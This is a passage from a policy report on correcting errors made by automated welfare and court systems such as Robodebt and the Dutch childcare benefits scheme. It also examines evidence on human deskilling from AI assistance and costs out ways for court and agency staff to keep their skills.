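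The Court accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people while they waited and might never recover the money. The cost depends largely on how quickly the agency holds hearings. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, each receives $1,000 a month, and 60 percent eventually win. If hearings take three months, continued payments come to $3 million, of which $1.8 million goes to people entitled to it. The other $1.2 million goes to people who lose their appeals, and it would fall to $400,000 if hearings took one month. Continuing payments therefore gives the agency a reason to decide appeals quickly, because it bears a cost of delay that would otherwise fall on the claimant.

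The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally not recover a debt while the person disputes it. Software has to follow that rule too. Barnold Law (2022) quotes an adviser whose client, a woman with a brain injury, kept getting calls demanding repayment during her appeal. The agency said a computer was making the calls "and they can't be overridden".

### What a full error review would have changed

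Continued payments protect people who appeal, but an effective review also has to reach those who don't and prevent the error from happening again. The table shows what each part of such a review would probably have changed.

| Part of the review | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the software's role | Casual workers could have seen that the department had spread their pay evenly. | Parents could have challenged the use of nationality years earlier. |
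| Usable reasons | A fortnightly breakdown would have shown pay in weeks when the person had no job. | Parents would have known which document or payment was in dispute. |
| Payments continue during an appeal | People could have disputed a debt without losing benefits or tax refunds. | Families could have kept their childcare and put off repaying large sums. |
| A reviewer who starts afresh | Little, because the tribunal already did this. | A lot, if the reviewer could also reduce an excessive repayment. |
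| A search for everyone affected | The early rulings would have led to checks of every averaged debt. | The ombudsman's findings in 2017 would have led to checks of other agencies' clients. |
| Correction without a new application | Nobody would have missed the later compensation by failing to register. | Victims already in the state's records could have been paid sooner. |
| Compensation | People could have received money for illness and other losses before 2026. | Earlier payments might have kept some families out of further debt. |
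| A fix to the cause | Ending averaging in 2017 would have spared everyone who got a debt notice later. | Officials would have removed nationality from the model and allowed partial repayment. |

Notice and reasons help mainly people who can act on them. In Robodebt, finding and correcting the affected cases would have done the most good, because one faulty calculation had produced all the debts. An agency that loses a case over a widely used rule or calculation should have to choose, within a fixed time, between applying the ruling to everyone and appealing it. The Royal Commission recommended slightly less, calling for the agency to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention and for the new tribunal to publish them.

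Australia still has no such duty. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services said it would review another group of disputed debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than a recent tribunal decision, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

Compensation also has to leave people better off. Welfare systems often count a lump sum as income, which can reduce the recipient's benefits. The Australian government has promised to exempt the new Robodebt payments from income tests and tax, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

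### When AI has shaped a court ruling

A litigant who learns that AI shaped a ruling can ask the judge to correct it or can appeal, but the deadlines are short. In US federal civil cases, a party generally has 28 days to ask the judge to amend a judgment and 30 days to appeal. A judge can reopen a case later because of a mistake or new evidence, but usually only within a year.

A litigant will rarely get a ruling overturned just by showing that the judge used AI. An appeal court normally asks what went wrong and whether it affected the result. The litigant has a stronger case if the ruling relies on invented precedents, as in Georgia, or on information that the parties never had a chance to answer. They could also argue that the judge let the software make the decision. Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award on a similar ground. If the judge used AI only to polish sentences,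 the ruling will almost certainly stand.

Whether an appeal can repair the harm also depends on the type of mistake. Appeal courts usually decide questions of law for themselves, so they can correct an AI error about a statute without knowing its source. They are much more reluctant to overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, partly because the judge saw the witnesses. That reason for deference is weaker if the judge relied on an AI summary of the testimony. A litigant who can prove this should be able to ask the appeal court to examine the evidence more closely or to order a new hearing before a different judge.

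If an AI summary omits testimony that would have helped a litigant, the ruling may show no trace of it, and in most cases the litigant will never find out. Courts generally don't let litigants question judges about how they reached a decision, and Quebec's guidelines don't require judges to disclose their use of AI. By the time a leak or a complaint reveals the omission, the deadline for an appeal may have passed.

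Courts could require judges to disclose when AI has summarised evidence, researched the law or drafted reasons, and to keep the tool's output under seal. An appeal court could then inspect it without exposing the judge's private notes. The time limit for challenging the use of AI should start when the litigant learns of it. If judges worry that every losing party will then appeal, courts can exempt spelling checks and similar uses from disclosure and require litigants to point to a specific error or omission.

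Even with disclosure, someone who lost by default may not know the case existed. If the Los Angeles court found that its tool had misread one kind of ownership document, it could list every judgment that relied on such a document and write to the debtors. In criminal cases, a court that discovers a faulty risk score could give public defenders a list of the people affected.

### The cost of finding everyone

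Agencies can object that searching for everyone affected is expensive and may find few people who are owed anything. A recent British exercise gives this objection some support. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had taken too narrow a view of the help some Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claimants need with social situations. DWP later wrote to about 275,000 people who might have benefited from one part of the ruling, and 4,800 asked for a review. It also checked about 31,000 cases in which the claimant had died or was terminally ill. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) appears to attribute about 220 payments, worth £1.3 million in total, to these 31,000 cases.

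Fewer than 2 percent of the people who received a letter replied. Perhaps few recipients had lost money, but asking people to apply again also misses those who didn't appeal the first time. DWP itself reviewed the cases of another 326,000 people, whom it considered more likely to benefit. Reviewing the most likely cases without waiting for a request and inviting the others to ask is a reasonable compromise when records can't show exactly who lost out.

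Software errors can be easier to trace if the agency records which version of the program and which rule it applied to each claim. The agency can also check a sample before committing to a full search. Suppose a tool may have misread pay slips in 5,000 claims, and checking a file takes half an hour at $40 an hour. A full search would cost $100,000. If 20 of the first 200 files contain a wrongful denial, the agency can expect to find about 500 in all, at a cost of about $200 per wrongful denial. If the sample contains none, the agency can check only the riskiest of the remaining claims and tell the other claimants how to request a review.

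Delaying the correction of errors can cost a government more than searching for them. The Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily reports that the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

The other objection is that people need to be able to treat old decisions as final. This is persuasive in disputes between two private parties. A creditor who won a judgment five years ago may have spent the money, and reopening the case could be unfair if the creditor did nothing wrong. The objection is much weaker when an agency has wrongly kept money from a claimant, because correcting the mistake takes nothing from another person who relied on the decision. The court that reopened the Robodebt settlement noted that doing so would harm no third party.

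Australia had also abolished the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which let the government pursue claimants over old payments. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit, but the government has not done so, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*. While the government can pursue old debts without a time limit, it has little basis for refusing to correct its own mistakes because they are too old.

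## How to keep human skill without making litigants pay for it

Audits, appeals and error reviews need people who can decide a case without the software. An auditor who can't work out a claimant's income from pay slips can't tell whether the program calculated it correctly. People keep that ability by practising. But if AI help makes decisions more accurate, practising unaided on real cases puts litigants and claimants at greater risk of a wrong decision.

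### Bainbridge's argument about automation

The problem is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where companies automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. An operator who only watches gets no practice at running the process. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge that is rarely used gets harder to recall. Yet when the system fails, the operator typically has to do something unusual, which takes more skill than average.

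Early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have that experience. Benefits agencies that adopt AI face the same prospect. A caseworker who decided claims by hand for ten years may sense that a proposed denial is wrong, while someone hired after the agency adopted the tool may never have worked through a whole claim alone.

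Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Keeping a log is no substitute, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since staff rarely have to step in. One part of the argument is weaker in an office, because a caseworker who has forgotten a rule can usually look it up, while a plant operator may have only seconds to react.

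### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. The best-known field evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards.

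The software may not have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that the extra workload could be to blame. The later patients were also slightly younger, though more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes another objection, that the number of adenomas the doctors found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even with the software on, the doctors found an adenoma in only 25.3 percent of patients, less often than before it arrived, so something other than skill may have changed.

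A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before that period and 27.2 percent after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before and 36.3 percent after. Neither change was significant, although some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

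The two studies may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software before researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish result would reflect a lapse of attention. That would be more worrying for an agency whose staff alternate between aided and unaided work than for one whose tool breaks down for months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

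### Learning with AI and then working without it

Experiments on learning give firmer evidence about cause, but most cover minutes or hours. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for those who hadn't. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may explain some of that gap. They corrected this flaw in a second experiment with 585 people and found a smaller gap, 71 percent compared with 77 percent.

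How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later worked without it. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked without AI throughout. Because participants chose how to use the AI, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated, but the groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand.

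*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises comparable results from other fields. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards without it, though a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. In the study closest to a reviewer's job, people checked claims over several weeks. They were more accurate while using AI, but over that period their accuracy before each use didn't measurably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after each use declined.

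An agency may not notice such a decline in its ordinary results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask AI for help in the middle stage. Those who asked for help did better with it than they later did alone, so a manager who saw only the assisted results would have overestimated their skill.

Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students, some of whom used AI to summarise the law on an unfamiliar subject. When all the students later applied that law to a client's problem without AI, those who had used AI earlier did better. But they could consult their own summaries, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, so they may have just had better notes. Their scores on a closed-book test were no worse than the other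 group's. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain lasted at least a week.

### How much of this applies to courts and benefits offices

There is little evidence about the officials themselves. Douglas Martin, in *Making tax and social security decisions*, interviewed union members and stewards in two large British government departments and found significant deskilling among staff who decide tax and benefit claims. The cause was "lean" working, a management method that standardises tasks to save time. An agency can therefore weaken its staff's judgment without using AI, and switching off an AI tool wouldn't restore skills already lost to rigid procedures.

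Evidence on judges and lawyers is mostly opinion. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* quotes a judge who fears "cognitive atrophy" among young lawyers. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defence. The interviewees wanted limits on reliance on AI, but 59 percent of them had never used it professionally, so their concern was mostly a prediction.

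The colonoscopy findings transfer poorly to paperwork because a clerk can reread a page, while a doctor has to notice a shape in a moving picture. The coding and mathematics experiments involved people who were still learning, so they are more relevant to new caseworkers than to experienced ones. The online volunteers had no reason to care about a wrong answer, whereas an official may have to defend one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skill development across a population. For courts and agencies, the risk seems most plausible where new staff receive finished answers, but nobody knows how large it is.

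### The price of practice in Los Angeles

The trial of the Los Angeles court's Default Assistant provides enough figures to estimate how many errors practice on live cases would add. Suppose the court reserves 10 percent of its 30,000 yearly requests, or 3,000, for staff to review without the tool. In the trial, students judged the payment-date requirement correctly 78 percent of the time alone and 88 percent with the tool. If court staff performed the same way, the reserved cases would produce about 300 more wrong findings a year on that requirement. The average gain across all seven requirements was 5.3 percentage points, which implies about 1,100 more wrong findings a year in total.

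Most of these errors might not hurt debtors. At the detection rates Worledge and colleagues report, about 270 of the 300 payment-date errors would be valid requests wrongly rejected, which would mainly delay the debt buyer. The other 30 or so would be missed defects, though that estimate rests on a difference of only two cases in the trial. Court staff could miss many more, since they seem to catch few bad requests now.

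Alternatively, staff could decide the 3,000 cases first and have the AI check their findings before any order issues. The tool saved students 12.8 seconds on each of seven requirements, or about 90 seconds a case, so the court would lose at least 75 hours of time savings a year. It would lose the same 75 hours if staff worked without AI at all, so the check itself adds only the time needed to compare the two sets of answers. If that took a minute per case, it would add 50 hours a year, or ten minutes for each of the 300 payment-date errors it prevented.

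This calculation assumes that people who decide first and then see the AI's answer are as accurate as people who use the tool throughout, which the trial didn't test. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may defend it against a correct objection, or give up a correct answer because the tool gave a different one. At the end of the Minnesota experiment, students used AI to revise analyses they had written without it. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made results worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

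It is also unclear whether one unaided case in ten is enough to maintain skill. In Poland, doctors worked without the software in nearly half of the examinations after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. If the software caused that fall, a 10 percent reserve may be far too small.

### Five ways to practise

A court or agency could combine several of these options.

| Option | Cost to litigants | Cost in time | Likely effect on skill |
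|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Small, if the later check works as well as full assistance | Loses the time savings and adds a comparison | Good, because staff do the whole task and get prompt feedback |
| Practice on closed cases | None | Staff time, plus the work of establishing correct answers | Good for known problems, weaker for new ones |
| Unaided work on reversible matters | Some errors and delay, which the office can later correct | Loses the time savings in those cases | Limited to the skills those matters need |
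| Rotation between aided and unaided work | More errors in unaided periods, unless someone checks the results | Loses the time savings in those periods | Broad, but the amount needed is unknown |
| Protected training for new staff | None on closed cases, and little on live ones if a supervisor checks | A slower start and supervisors' time | Probably the largest, because new staff have no earlier experience to rely on |

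Closed cases are the best place to start, because staff can practice on them without putting any debtor at risk. Suppose the Los Angeles court prepared 100 old files the way the researchers did for their audit, which would take about 70 hours. If ten staff members then each reviewed all 100 at the students' unaided pace, they would need about 95 hours combined. The whole exercise would take about 165 hours and give each person 100 cases of practice.

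The court could also choose which files staff practise on. Someone who practised on 100 ordinary requests would see only about four that the court should refuse outright, while a practice set could include 30. Staff would learn at once whether they were right, which they seldom do in live cases. Some practice files could include a wrong AI recommendation for them to catch. Putting false recommendations into live work would be a mistake, because staff would stop trusting the system, as Bainbridge warned about artificial failures in industrial plants. Practice files can't prepare staff for a fault nobody has foreseen.

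Courts and agencies can decide which live decisions staff make alone by considering how easily a mistake could be reversed. If a clerk wrongly asks a debt buyer for a corrected document, the company can object or send it again. After a wrong judgment, someone can lose part of their wages before they know the case exists. The court could therefore let staff send papers back without AI but require an AI check before granting a judgment. Benefits agencies can leave fewer decisions to staff alone, because even a late payment can cause a family to lose its home.

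A rotation needs to include the task that people would otherwise always hand to the AI. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that a machine may always take over one narrow skill first, and offers no sure remedy. In Los Angeles, that skill would probably be searching a long file for a payment date, because the tool helps a lot with that. A schedule that counted only hours worked without AI could leave that task out.

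New staff may be able to train with some help from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six people. Given Liu and colleagues' results, a training tool for caseworkers should probably offer hints after a first attempt and hold back the full answer. Fan proposes experiments that would test this directly by varying whether AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

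Teaching people to use AI is a separate task. Chen and Bao studied such training in a randomised experiment with 164 law students (*Training for Technology*, 2026). Even this training is far from standard in courts. The National Center for State Courts knew of no American state court system that required AI training for judicial officers, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

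### Whether a lottery for unaided cases is fair

If a court still wants practice on live cases without an AI check, choosing the cases by lottery is better than leaving the choice to staff, who might pick people unlikely to complain. A lottery also spreads the risk evenly between rich and poor. But spreading the risk evenly doesn't justify giving anyone a worse process.

A court that reserves cases for practice without AI can't rely much on the usual defence of randomised trials, that nobody yet knows which process is better, because it already believes that AI makes its decisions more accurate. The Polish colonoscopy trial went ahead without patients' consent partly because examinations with and without the software were both routine care. A court could make the same argument for unaided review while it remains common, but the argument would weaken as AI help becomes standard.

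Defenders of a lottery can reply that institutions already let people learn on real cases. Junior doctors treat patients and new judges hear their first trials, because otherwise there would be no experienced doctors or judges later. The comparison is fair, but hospitals also supervise junior doctors and step in when they make mistakes. The comparison is therefore a better argument for letting clerks practice unaided and checking their decisions before they take effect than for letting those decisions stand unchecked.

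Consent would solve the problem, but courts would have trouble getting it. Most debt defendants in Los Angeles never answer the lawsuit, so they are unlikely to answer a request to take part in staff training. The debt buyer can't consent to a risk that falls on the debtor. Benefits agencies can at least ask claimants, though some may fear that refusing will count against them. If mostly confident claimants agreed, their cases would bias a study but could still give staff useful practice.

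Where people can't consent, the court should remove as much of the added risk as it can. A notice about the programme won't protect defendants who never open the court's letters. The court could exclude cases that might lead to jail or eviction, and have the AI or a second person check the decisions in the remaining cases before they take effect.

### What courts and agencies owe to future litigants

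The reason to accept any drawbacks of keeping human skill now is that the AI may fail later. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises the questions of how likely a failure is, how long it would last, and how important and urgent the task is. A court can manage without a scheduling tool for a week, but a benefits agency that loses its only means of deciding claims may leave people without money for food. Failures can also be legal rather than technical, as when Poland abandoned its job-centre profiling after losing in court.

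Suppose the Los Angeles tool were unavailable for one month each year, and staff who hadn't practised were then six percentage points less accurate on payment dates than those who had. Six points is the size of the Polish drop, used here only for illustration. With 2,500 requests in that month, lack of practice would cause 150 wrong findings. A lottery that caused 300 wrong findings every year would do more harm than good, even if it preserved skill perfectly and prevented all 150.

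The calculation changes if practice also helps staff catch the tool's mistakes while it is working, because the 27,000 requests outside the lottery then matter more than the month without the tool. If regular practice kept staff just over one percentage point more accurate on those requests, it would prevent about 300 wrong findings, about as many as it caused. No study has measured that benefit. Practice on closed cases might also provide it, without causing those errors.

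Future litigants also need officials who can apply a rule that the software doesn't yet contain. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that putting a court's current practice into software makes it harder to change. Staff who have only answered the tool's questions may struggle to work out what new questions it should include.

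Skilled staff are also of limited use as a backup if too few remain. The Swedish city of Trelleborg cut its social benefits caseworkers from 11 to three after it automated decisions, according to the Eticas Foundation. If each caseworker could decide 100 applications a month by hand, the full team could handle 1,100 and the remaining three only 300. If the city had to withdraw the system, the backlog could grow by up to 800 applications a month, even if those three had kept up their skills. An agency that relies on people as its backup therefore has to keep enough of them or have a firm arrangement to bring trained staff back quickly.
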